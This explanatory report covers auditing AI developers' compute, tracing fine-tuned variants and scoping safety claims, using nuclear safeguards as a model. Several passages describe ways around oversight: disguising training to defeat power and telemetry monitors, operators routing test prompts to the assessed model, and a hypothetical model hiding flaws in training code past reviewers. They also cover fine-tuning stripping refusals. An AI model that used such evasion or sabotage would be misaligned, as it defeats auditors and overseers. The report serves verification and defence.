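### How nuclear inspectors treat missing material

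Nuclear inspectors have used a similar balance for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. In its *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA (2022) defines "material unaccounted for" as

(opening stock + increases − decreases) − closing stock.

A plant that starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg should have 550 kg left. If staff measure 548 kg, 2 kg is unaccounted for. Some discrepancy is normal in plants that process powders and liquids, so inspectors compare it with the expected measurement error. The IAEA's standard values for this error, which date from the 1970s, are 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 1% for plutonium reprocessing and 25% for separate waste storage. In a plant that handles 5,000 kg of plutonium a year, a 1% error is 50 kg, enough for several weapons. The IAEA also uses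 seals and cameras.

The IAEA treats countable items differently from powders and liquids. Where a site holds only sealed items such as fuel assemblies, the amount unaccounted for should be zero, and any other result calls for an investigation. Operations resemble the powders and liquids, but chips are countable. Suppose the company's purchase records show 100,000 chips and its job schedulers cover only 96,000. The 4% gap would be hard to see in an account of operations with a 5% error, but a count of chips would clearly show 4,000 unaccounted for. An auditor could find the example developer's research cluster this way without measuring any computation.

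Compute is harder to account for than uranium because the company or auditor has to record its use as it happens. Inspectors who doubt a uranium figure can usually measure the stock again, but they can't go back and measure a past hour of chip time.

The IAEA's expected errors are also standard deviations, which describe a typical error rather than the largest possible one. Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF* explains that a loss is hard to detect if it is small compared with the standard deviation. If the 5% in the example were a standard deviation, and the auditor accepted a false alarm in 5% of honest accounts, an undeclared run would need about 5.1 × 10²⁵ operations for the auditor to have a 95% chance of detecting it. A run of 10²⁵ operations would raise the alarm about 16% of the time.

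Adding up several periods can make missing compute easier to detect. If 10²⁵ operations were missing in each of four quarters, and the errors in each quarter were independent, the chance of an alarm would rise from 16% to about 36%. The chance would not rise if every quarter had the same error, such as a wrong assumption about the chips' efficiency.

### What changed after Iraq

Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA inspected Iraq's declared facilities at the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre twice a year. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) reports that these facilities occupied little more than a quarter of the site. After the war the UN Security Council ordered much wider inspections, and in July 1991 Iraq declared nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. The accounts for the declared facilities could still have balanced, because they had never included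 this uranium.

Electricity was one of the early clues. Iraq said its Tarmiya site made transformers, but inspectors noticed that the site had needed a huge electrical load and had many identical distribution cabinets, which did not fit that use. Intelligence reports and photographs later helped identify it as a uranium enrichment plant.

In 1991, the IAEA began reviewing how to better detect undeclared nuclear material and activities. The review led to the Additional Protocol of 1997, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. NTI, a nuclear security nonprofit, describes the protocol as a response to a loophole that had left undeclared facilities beyond the IAEA's reach.

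The IAEA now states which kind of conclusion it has reached. In 2024, 137 countries had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol. For 75 of them, the IAEA concluded that *all* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, while for 61 it could reach a conclusion only about *declared* material.

Baker and colleagues make the same distinction for AI, between accounting for everything that known data centres did and establishing that there are no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. A balanced account is evidence only of the first. For the second, they suggest sources such as whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence agencies and satellite images. An auditor of a single company could also send confirmation requests to its chip suppliers and to cloud companies.

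### Estimating operations from chip-hours and electricity

The worked example assumed that someone could measure, to within 5%, the number of operations delivered. Chips have no simple external meter for this. Baker and colleagues note that utilisation can vary from below 1% to around 90%, and they describe three ways to account for the work a chip does.

The simplest method is to count the hours that chips were active and assume that declared work ran efficiently. The company's 100,000 chips provide 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. At 50% utilisation, a declared run of 10²⁶ operations would account for 56 million of them. But if an honest company achieved only 40%, the run would have taken 69 million, and about 14 million hours would look suspicious. Assuming a lower utilisation would avoid this false alarm but could let more undeclared work go undetected.

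An auditor could instead measure electricity and convert it into operations, but the company and auditor would have to agree on whether repeated operations count. Developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again. Repeating all the calculations that produce the model's outputs adds a third to the work, so a training run that needs 10²⁶ operations without repetition would execute 1.33 × 10²⁶. The difference is twice the assumed metering error.

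The other option is to check whether a chip's power use over time has the pattern expected from the declared work.

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested how much an auditor could learn from an electricity meter if the operator were trying to deceive them. They measured one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip. The energy needed for an operation ranged from about 0.8 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule, depending mostly on the number format, and it still varied twofold within a single format. The same meter reading could therefore reflect very different amounts of computing, even if the meter is perfectly accurate.

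They report how much hidden work a meter can't rule out, as a share of what the chip could do at full speed in its declared format. Their cautious upper limit is 1.16, which is above 1 because hidden work might use a faster format. In experiments, they hid work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity. The upper limit fell to 0.059 under extra conditions, including that the auditor could repeat the declared work and observe the chip's clock speed. No reliable method of observing the clock speed is ready for use.

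Kimpson and colleagues did not work out a limit for a whole data centre, so applying their figures to the example gives only a sense of scale. For the example's 100,000 chips, 0.41 would be 3.2 × 10²⁶ operations, enough for three undeclared runs of 10²⁶. Even 0.059 would be 4.6 × 10²⁵, about three times the error in the example. An error of 5% may be realistic if a company cooperates and the auditor can test its job records. It is far too optimistic for an auditor who has only an electricity meter and doesn't trust the company.

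### How ready the technical proposals are

| Proposal | Part of the balance it would check | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from cloud companies | Capacity available | Technically possible, but existing reports may lack detail |
| Workload classification | The split between training, inference and other work | Tests on single chips and simulated data centres |
| Repeating parts of declared training | Declared training | Demonstrated in research, with no secure version for large rival organisations |
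| Attestation by chips | Most entries | Some security features exist, but not the full system |

A cloud company knows how many chips each customer rented and for how long. Similar work in carbon accounting suggests that these records may not be enough to find unreported training or use. *Reconciling Bottom-Up Metrics with Top-Down Reporting for Cloud Carbon Accounting* (2026) proposes a way to make the emissions of individual computing jobs add up to the totals that cloud companies report, but finds the companies' reports too coarse, opaque and inconsistent for a credible match. Its method also takes the residual, the part of the total that the known jobs don't explain, and divides it among those jobs. That is reasonable for sharing out emissions, but an auditor looking for undeclared training should keep the residual separate, since it may be the only sign of a missing job.

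**Workload classification.** Training and inference use electricity in different patterns, which software can learn to recognise. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes a test on one Nvidia H200 chip, using 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. The software distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy. The researchers also tried four ways of disguising training as inference. For three of the four, a strengthened detector caught at least 99% of the disguised training.

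Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, trained a detector on a recording of permitted work and had it flag anything else. In 23.4 hours of recordings, it flagged at least 99.9% of the short time windows that contained prohibited training. In continuous use, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, usually within a few seconds. However, it can fail without warning if the operator corrupts the recording it learns from.

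It also gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. A working system would have to combine signals from many chips before alerting anyone.

Measuring a whole building's power use would need much less equipment. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a data centre's total power use and looked for the regular rhythm of a large training run. It detected at least 96% of undisguised runs, with a false alarm rate of 1%. Of eight ways to disguise training, one worked well over short periods, hiding it in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the detection method still caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way. These simulated results are weaker evidence than measurements from a real data centre, where many kinds of work overlap.

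Chips also have built-in counters for power, temperature and activity. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses these to classify 152 workloads, including 59 disguised training jobs, without slowing the chips. This would add little overhead for a company checking its own clusters. An outside auditor would have to trust the counters, which an operator might be able to falsify.

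Even a perfect classifier wouldn't identify which model was running. Baker and colleagues add that separating training from inference is too coarse for most of the rules they consider, because developers increasingly use inference to generate training data.

A training transcript records a run's data, code and intermediate weights. An auditor can check it by loading the weights from one point, repeating the next stretch of training, and comparing the result with the weights the company saved. Baker and colleagues trace the idea of policing large training runs through compute monitoring to a 2023 proposal by Shavit. Choi and colleagues demonstrated a way to verify transcripts that same year.

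Repeating 1% of a run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy 1,000 of the example's chips for about a month. This would confirm that a declared run was real, which matters because a company could shrink the residual by exaggerating the size of its declared runs. But like vouching for a register entry, it cannot reveal a run that the company left out.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests doing these checks in a data centre that both sides trust. Operators would also keep a registry of workloads and show that a large enough share of their chip-hours did not go to a prohibited training run. Baker and colleagues say researchers still need better tests for false code and data.

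In remote attestation, a protected part of a chip produces a signed statement about what the chip is running, which an auditor can check remotely. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes using such protected parts to measure and classify computing work without showing the auditor the customer's code or data.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes the most complete version of this approach. The hardware would issue a receipt for every job, and the company would show that none of the receipts belonged to a prohibited run and that they added up to the data centre's capacity. This could also reveal small jobs, including fine-tunes, because each job would have its own receipt and its compute wouldn't have to exceed the error in a total to be noticed.

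The hardware for this is not ready. Kimpson and colleagues write that power measurement would need tamper-resistant circuits and trusted monitoring software that "do not yet exist". Baker and colleagues warn that some existing chips may have to be replaced. These gaps also make it harder to reach the two highest assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose.

None of these studies compared the compute available to a working AI developer with its recorded use. A pilot could start without new hardware, using chip purchase records, cloud bills and job scheduler logs. Its most useful result would be the amount of compute left unaccounted for at a company trying to be honest, which would show whether 5% is a realistic error.

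### Compute-reporting rules

The United States briefly required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, under a 2023 executive order. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) proposed making such reports routine. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), companies would have reported quarterly on models above that threshold and on large computing clusters, including their plans for the next six months.

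The proposal covered clusters capable of at least 10²⁰ operations a second with fast connections between chips. The 100,000 chips in the worked example reach exactly that figure, and at 40% utilisation they could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. Under these thresholds, officials would have learned about the company's capacity and its largest models but not its smaller runs or its inference, so they could not have drawn up a full balance.

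BIS's proposed reporting rule relied mainly on the executive order and the Defense Production Act, according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. The government has since repealed the order, as Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* mentions. It appears to have neither finalized the reporting rule nor formally withdrawn it.

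China collects more information about capacity. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) reports that operators declare their computing capacity every quarter, that officials inspect a random sample of at least a tenth of machine rooms, and that provincial authorities check electricity and traffic meters. Random inspection makes these figures more credible than unchecked declarations. But the statistics add up the theoretical top speed of the equipment in each region and do not record what anyone used it for.

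Neither the American state laws nor the EU's AI Act requires a company to show that its declared models account for all its computing.

### Objections to relying on compute

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computing, so a dangerous model may eventually need too little to stand out in compute records. If the requirement falls by two-thirds each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, which is less than the 5% error in the example. The error may also grow, since 5% of the operations on a cluster four times as large is 6.2 × 10²⁵. This is a strong objection to using a fixed compute threshold to measure danger. It is weaker for the largest training runs, which remain visible as long as they use a substantial share of a company's chips.

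Training can also be split across several sites. Separate accounts for each data centre could miss a run that is large only in total, so an account should cover the whole company, including rented chips. Scattered chips whose owners are not on the list are much harder to find. Baker and colleagues calculate that 100 high-end gaming chips have about as much computing power as 33 Nvidia H100s, so monitoring such small amounts would reach into the consumer market. A compute account is therefore better suited to checking established developers than to finding every possible one.

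Inference is a growing problem because it can improve a model's answers or generate training data for its successor. In the example, the company could truthfully declare 12 × 10²⁵ operations as inference even if half of them went towards building the next model. The residual would not change, but the company's development effort would look smaller than it was. Companies could reduce this problem by reporting inference separately for customer use, internal deployments and data generation. An auditor could then compare the customer share with sales records and examine samples of the rest.

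Developers have good reasons to keep details of their computing confidential. Baker and colleagues suggest automated checks that would reveal little more than whether a developer had complied. Inspectors could read meters on site under the owner's supervision, as they do in nuclear plants.

In nuclear accounting, a country can also protect commercial secrets by asking the IAEA to draw a separate accounting boundary around a sensitive process. Inspectors then measure what goes in and out without studying the process itself. An AI auditor could treat a research cluster the same way, recording its chips, its electricity and any weights that leave it. The company's experiments would stay private, and the auditor would report the cluster's computing separately and mark its purpose as unverified.

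## Tracing forks and fine-tunes outside the developer

A developer's register and compute account cover only the computers it owns or rents, but people outside the company can also make variants. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download a copy and change it. If it keeps the weights private and sells a fine-tuning service, customers supply training data, and the developer trains and runs a variant for each of them.

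Variants made through a fine-tuning service are much easier to count. The developer runs every training job, so it could use its records to count the variants its customers have made. Outsiders have to rely on the developer for that number because the variants stay on its servers.

Once a model's weights are published, nobody has a full list of its variants. Hugging Face can count variants uploaded to its site, but not those on private computers. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues note in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) that private repositories in companies and research labs hold many more models than public ones. Some private variants have many users. According to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, the coding company Cursor made its Composer model by fine-tuning a large Chinese model.

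### How many variants exist

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected metadata for all 1.86 million models then public on Hugging Face. Uploaders can tag a model with its parent's name, and the researchers used these tags to link fine-tunes, merged models, quantised models and adapters (small add-on sets of weights) into family trees. One tree starts with IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 146 variants over five generations, only 18 of them made directly from IBM's model. Some families run to nearly 40 generations, so the latest variant may be dozens of changes away from the model somebody assessed.

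The trees include only the relationships that uploaders recorded. Horwitz and colleagues report that fewer than 30% of models on Hugging Face name a parent. A model with no stated parent may be an original or an undeclared variant, so the share of variants could be from just under 30% to nearly 100%.

The total is also growing quickly. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) counted 2,942,466 public models. Users created about 1.15 million of them in 2025, or roughly 3,100 a day, compared with about 100,000 in all of 2022.

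Counts of variants differ even for a single model family. Qwen, the open model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, had 151,448 variants on Hugging Face by August 2026, and users were adding 180 to 210 a day, according to a Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that Qwen had more than 300,000. The larger figure presumably includes other sites, since the Chinese trade body CCPIT says the smaller one covers only Hugging Face.

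The totals also depend on which ancestor each variant is attributed to. Hugging Face's third-largest source of variants is Unsloth, a community account that publishes compressed and ready-to-fine-tune builds, many based on Qwen. A fine-tune of one of these Qwen builds counts toward Unsloth if variants are grouped by immediate parent, and toward Qwen if they are grouped by original ancestor.

Download counts are a poor measure of how many variants exist. Alibaba's models were downloaded more than 3 billion times in six months, but one person or automated system can download the same file repeatedly, and most people who download a model may never change it.

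### How well uploaders document variants

Several studies have measured documentation on Hugging Face, using different samples and tests. Laufer and colleagues checked whether each model had a model card. Erfan and colleagues used software to extract standard fields from the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) searched the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded models for safety-related keywords. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) gives the share of models that declare their training data.

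| Information | Share of models with it | Models examined |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | 67% | 1.86 million |
| Parent model | Under 30% | About 1.5 million |
| Training data | 7.1% | Hugging Face models in general |
| Licence | 73% | 97,940 with over 100 downloads |
| Technical limitations | 17% | The same 97,940 |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.8% | The same 97,940 |
| Any safety-related keyword | 75% | The 500 most downloaded |

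The last two rows differ partly because including a single keyword is much easier than including a safety-risk assessment, and partly because the most popular models tend to come from large organisations. The 9.8% may also be too low, because the software found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, which suggests that it misses some information in the cards.

Documentation can also be wrong. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) reports a finding by Chen and colleagues that 96% of 1.82 million models had at least one critical field missing or incorrect. One faulty field was enough for a model to be counted, so the figure doesn't show how many models name the wrong parent.

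Naming a model's parent correctly is hard because many cards name only the original ancestor. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) examined more than 800,000 models and estimated that at most about a fifth had cards naming the immediate parent. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested 2,055 variants whose parents were known and found the right parent 54.3% of the time just by extracting model names from the card. In a survey for *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), only 27.9% of people who publish models and 31.4% of those who use them had managed to trace the lineage of models they wanted to reuse.

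Information tends to disappear as models pass from one developer to the next. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent model's card is on average about twice as long as its child's, and that about 30% of variants' cards contain phrases showing that software generated them.

Licences change too, in 15% of the 320,065 parent-child links the researchers examined. Google's Gemma licence, for example, prohibits certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a variant to include the terms. The most common replacements are the Apache 2.0 and MIT licences, which have no such restrictions. A safety case that relies on a licence to prevent misuse may therefore not hold for variants, even if the original developer enforces the licence.

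The new licence may be incomplete. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) found that 95.8% of 4,077 models labelled with permissive licences lacked the full licence text.

### Why the parent's assessment does not carry over

In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data is harmless and the user has no bad intentions. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several later studies with the same result. Keeping the weights private doesn't prevent the problem. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which researchers removed protections from GPT-4 by fine-tuning it, although OpenAI had never published the model's weights.

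*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports tests of three audio models using four harmless fine-tuning datasets and two safety benchmarks. Fewer than 10% of attempts to get harmful answers succeeded before fine-tuning, and up to 87% succeeded afterwards. The models could still detect harmful requests internally, but they had stopped refusing them. The researchers had selected harmless recordings likely to cause this effect, so 87% is closer to a worst case than to what an ordinary customer should expect.

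Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that seems unrelated to the training task. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites two findings from 2025. Betley and colleagues showed that misalignment can spread well beyond a narrow fine-tuning task, and Cloud and colleagues showed that behavioural traits can pass to a model through seemingly unrelated training data. Someone who fine-tunes a model to write better invoices and tests only its invoices could miss either kind of change.

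Some findings about a parent are still useful for judging its variants:

| Finding about the parent | Variant of published weights | Variant from a fine-tuning service |
|---|---|---|
| It has dangerous knowledge | Probably still true | Probably still true |
| It lacks a dangerous ability | May no longer be true | May no longer be true |
| It refuses harmful requests | Needs a new test | Needs a new test |
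| Separate filters block harmful requests | Not true unless the new operator adds filters | True if the developer applies the same filters |
| The developer can switch it off | Not true | True |

Evidence of flaws in a parent model generally carries over to its variants better than evidence of safety does. Fine-tuning can easily leave a flaw in place, so the owner of a variant should assume the variant has the parent's known flaws until tests show otherwise.

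### How to test where a model came from

When documentation is missing or doubtful, investigators can look for evidence of descent in the model itself. If they have the weights of both the model and its suspected parent, they can compare them directly. Fine-tuning usually starts from the parent's weights and changes them only slightly, whereas two models trained separately from random starting points differ almost everywhere.

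Working out which model is the parent requires further evidence. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* uses a statistical property of the weights that tends to change in one direction as fine-tuning continues. In the researchers' tests, only one type of layer showed this pattern consistently.

Direct comparison of two models' weights is easy to defeat. Horwitz and colleagues point out that reordering the neurons in a layer rearranges the weights without changing what the model does. Someone hiding a copy could therefore shuffle the neurons, and investigators would have to match them up again before comparing the weights.

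Often only the model's answers are available. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, developed a test for this situation:

1. Choose short random prompts that different models are likely to continue in different ways.
2. Send them to the suspect model and the possible parent, and record the first token of each answer.
3. Calculate the share of prompts on which the two models agree.
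4. Do the same for the suspect and several control models that are not its ancestors.
5. Conclude that the suspect descends from the possible parent only if their agreement is significantly higher than the suspect's agreement with every control.

Suppose a suspect model matches its possible parent on 62% of 1,000 prompts and the closest control on 48%. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large. If the figures were 50% and 48%, chance alone would produce a gap of at least two points about 19% of the time, so the test would not detect descent.

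Nikolić and colleagues tested the method on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90–95% of the parents it named were correct, and it found 80–90% of the true parent-child pairs. With more prompts, it found more true pairs but also more false ones, because small similarities became statistically significant. In the example, a two-point gap would pass the usual 5% threshold with 4,000 prompts, even if the two models were similar only because their developers had used the same training data.

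The choice of controls strongly affects the results. With only four randomly chosen controls, the share of correct findings fell to 55% in one set of models and below 10% in a more varied set. If all the controls are general chatbots, a medical model may look as if it was derived from another medical model.

These error rates could be much worse in a search of a whole site. Most of the models in the experiments were variants, but an auditor might search 10,000 models for the 100 that descend from one faulty parent. If the test found 85 of the 100 and wrongly flagged 1% of the other 9,900, it would produce 99 false alarms, and more than half of its findings would be wrong. The auditor should treat such findings as leads to investigate, not as a count of the parent's descendants.

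The experiments also covered only models with up to 4 billion parameters and assumed that nobody was trying to evade the test. Heavy retraining or deliberate changes to a model's answers could hide its origin. Merging is a problem because the resulting model has several parents. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) warns that merging makes methods for reconstructing family trees unreliable.

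Distillation is even harder to detect. A model trained from scratch on another model's outputs doesn't start from that model's weights, so comparing weights would reveal no link. The two models might give similar answers, but so might unrelated models trained on the same data.

A third approach uses fingerprints, which are distinctive responses that a model and its variants share. A developer can train a fingerprint into a model before release, but Nikolić and colleagues note that this may reduce the model's quality and that later customisation can erase the fingerprint. Other methods look for responses that are already distinctive. *Stemma* (2026) builds a fingerprint from the source model's next-token probabilities, then queries the suspect model through an ordinary text interface. It assumes that the suspect model's operator isn't detecting fingerprint queries or altering the answers.

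*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method that lists a model's possible relatives instead of naming one. If the true relatives are among the candidates, the list includes all of them with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. This suits an auditor who would rather investigate several possible parents than risk relying on a single wrong answer.

### Checking that a hosted model is the one somebody assessed

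An auditor may also want to know whether the model customers use today is the one that passed assessment. A provenance test alone can't settle this. *Stemma*, for example, classes two models as related if they are identical or if one derives from the other. A fine-tune that had stopped refusing harmful requests would therefore still count as related to the assessed model.

A better check is to save the assessed model's answers to a secret set of prompts, then later give the hosted model the same prompts and compare its answers. The auditor first needs to know how often the unchanged model repeats its answers, because many services add randomness. If it normally gives the same answer on 98% of prompts and the hosted version matches the saved answers on only 90%, something has probably changed. The change could be in the weights, the system prompt or a filter, and any of these could affect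 the assessment.

Matching outputs are weaker evidence that a deployed model is the assessed one than differing outputs are that it has changed. If a change affects one prompt in 10,000, a check with 1,000 random prompts has less than a 10% chance of including one that reveals it. An operator who recognised the test could send the test prompts to the assessed model and other users' prompts to a different one. If the operator cooperates, the auditor can compare hashes of the weights, but this doesn't detect changes to system prompts or filters.

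### The European Union's one-third rule

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes its provider, and so legally responsible for the result, only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission's *General FAQ* gives the same test and says companies will meet it only in exceptional circumstances.

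For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, more than 5,000 times what the billion-token fine-tune in the compute account example needed. Almost no ordinary fine-tune would therefore reach it.

If a company can't estimate how much compute the original developer used, the law firm Freshfields says, it should set its threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. This can make the rule stricter for a company that knows less. If the original model used 10²⁴ operations, a company that knew this would have a threshold of 3.3 × 10²³, ten times the threshold for one that couldn't estimate it.

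Companies that cross the threshold have to document their modification and any new training data, but not the whole model. The European Commission says the high threshold lets the vast majority of developers build on existing models without excessive regulation. Given the number of uploads to Hugging Face, a much lower threshold could swamp regulators with documents about harmless models.

But compute is a poor guide to whether a variant is still safe. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals while using a tiny fraction of the threshold compute. Small changes could also add up. If five companies modified a model in turn, each using 30% of the original compute, they would together use 1.5 times as much as the original developer. If officials measured each change separately, none of the five would become a provider.

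The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. But they show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, and since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to fine providers of general-purpose models. The rule determines who has legal duties, but it wasn't designed to count variants, and regulators can't use it to find them.

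### Whether to track every variant

Tracking every variant is impossible once a developer has published the weights, because nobody has to report a copy on a private computer. Compute accounts don't help, because fine-tunes use too little compute to stand out. Tracking every variant may not be worthwhile either. Only 97,940 of the 2.94 million models that Erfan and colleagues counted, or 3.3%, had more than 100 downloads. If testing a model took a person an hour, testing each day's new Qwen variants alone would occupy about 25 people full time.

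This argument against a complete list of public variants is convincing but limited. A model with few downloads can still do harm, because a malicious user needs only one copy, and a company can serve a variant to millions of people without uploading it. Organisations can also trace the variants they use themselves. Nikolić and colleagues give the example of a company that discovers a flaw in a base model and must find which of its products derive from that model. That company can search a few hundred models and fix the ones it finds.

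Before publishing a model's weights, developers can test what a determined person could turn the model into. A team fine-tunes it to remove its safeguards and improve its dangerous abilities, then measures the result. If skilled testers spend $100,000 trying to make the model useful for building weapons and fail, that is evidence about every variant someone could make with similar skill and money, including those nobody will ever list.

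This evidence weakens as fine-tuning methods improve, and it doesn't cover people with larger budgets or better data. It also doesn't predict accidental faults, such as a medical fine-tune that starts giving dangerous advice. Because fine-tuning can easily remove refusals, a safety case for published weights should depend mainly on what the model can't do even after fine-tuning.

Researchers can also estimate how common a problem is by testing a random sample of a model's variants listed publicly on Hugging Face. If 60 of 300 randomly chosen variants had lost the original model's refusals, the share among all its listed variants would probably be about 20%, give or take 4.5 percentage points. The estimate would not apply to private copies or to variants whose uploaders hadn't named the parent model.

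A developer that sells fine-tuning has fewer excuses for not tracking variants. It knows about each one, holds the weights and decides whether to run them, so it could automatically repeat its refusal tests on each customer's variant before running it. It could then publish the number of variants it runs and the share that passed. Automated tests would still miss some of the broader changes in behaviour that fine-tuning can cause, so the developer would also need to examine a random sample of variants more closely.

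## Writing a claim that states its own coverage

A developer that doesn't know how many systems it runs can still make an honest assurance claim if the claim states only what the evidence supports.

### Three forms of claim

A listed claim covers only the systems it names. A bounding claim also covers other systems, on the argument that the tested system is at least as risky as any of them. In a complete claim, the developer states that it examined every system in a defined class and gives evidence that none is missing.

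| Form | Example | Evidence needed | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed | "We tested these 10 deployments" | Test results, and proof that the tested systems are the ones named | The developer has no reliable list of its other systems, or the reader doesn't need to know about them |
| Bounding | "We tested this deployment, and none of our others is riskier" | Test results, and a comparison with every other system | There are many similar systems and too little time to test each one |
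| Complete | "We tested all 12 deployments that can change training code" | Test results, and evidence that there is no thirteenth | The class is small and clearly defined, and the developer controls entry to it |

Nuclear inspectors already vary their wording in a similar way. The IAEA draws separate conclusions about "all" and "declared" material. Its conclusion for India, Israel and Pakistan is narrower, a listed claim that covers only the items "to which safeguards had been applied". It draws no conclusion for 15 countries with an outdated type of agreement.

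The IAEA also stops making a claim when it loses the evidence. In June 2026, Australia's delegate told the agency's board that inspectors could not draw any conclusion about previously declared material at key Iranian sites, including highly enriched uranium (Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, *Agenda item 5(c)*, 2026). An AI auditor who loses access to a company's job records should withdraw a claim of completeness rather than repeat last year's.

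All three forms need a date. The blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* points out that Anthropic's August risk report describes the company as of July 15, before it released Claude Opus 5. Applying the report to Opus 5 therefore requires a further argument.

### Why the most capable system may not be the most dangerous

Developers often base bounding claims on capability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not advance the capability frontier beyond the company's most capable model. In the February risk report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers, so the risk of automated R&D from Opus 4.6 or anything less capable was very low. According to METR, this argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Capability is a sensible basis for this particular bound because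 a model has to be able to do research before it can automate it.

For many other harms, the risk depends on more than a model's capability. Suppose the example developer's most capable model can hide a flaw in training code in half of its attempts, but human reviewers catch 99% of those flaws. Then 0.5% of attempts succeed. A weaker fine-tune can hide a flaw in only one attempt in ten, but nobody reviews its edits, so 10% of its attempts succeed, which is 20 times the rate of the more capable model.

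Two deployments of the same weights can also behave very differently if their safeguards differ. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 scores far above Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks, while Fable 5, a more heavily safeguarded version of the same model, performs only about as well as Opus 4.8. A test of Fable 5 as customers use it would therefore give no upper bound on the risk from Mythos 5.

Anthropic's February report missed a deployment of the models it assessed, the company's unfiltered contractor chats. The Next Web quotes Anthropic's admission that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the February risk from "very low" to "low".

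Capability varies by area. Anthropic describes Model 2 as slightly more capable than Mythos 5 overall but worse in some areas. If Model 2 passed a test in one of those areas, that would show little about Mythos 5.

### What a bounding claim has to show

The developer has to name a harm and show that, for that harm, the tested system is at least as bad as every other system on each factor that matters:

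| Factor | What the developer must show about the other systems | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | None is better at the tasks needed to cause this harm | The same short test on every set of weights |
| Inclination | None had training that makes it more likely to attempt the harm | Training records, and behavioural tests of each fine-tune |
| Safeguards | None has weaker ones | Live checks that filters and monitoring are running |
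| Permissions | None can reach more sensitive tools or data | Records from the access system |
| Users | None is open to less trustworthy people | Account records |

Often no single deployment is the worst on every factor. The developer can then build a worst-case deployment for testing, with its most capable weights and the weakest safeguards and widest permissions found in any deployment. If this version is acceptably safe, the real deployments probably are too, but a failure reveals little about them because none may combine all those features. The method also works poorly for testing a model's inclination to misbehave. A narrow fine-tune can develop bad behaviour that the most capable model lacks, so variants with unusual training need their own tests.

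The EU's Code of Practice includes a formal version of the bounding claim. A developer can do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one it has already assessed. The talk *The EU Code of Practice* gives the example of a company that shows its largest model is safe, applies similar safeguards to two smaller ones, and then has little more to do for them.

The Code's requirements, which appear in the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, go well beyond capability:

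- The developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- The new model must score no higher than the reference model on short tests of general and risk-specific capability, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
- There must be no known differences in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially raise the risk, and no other reasonable grounds to think it is higher.

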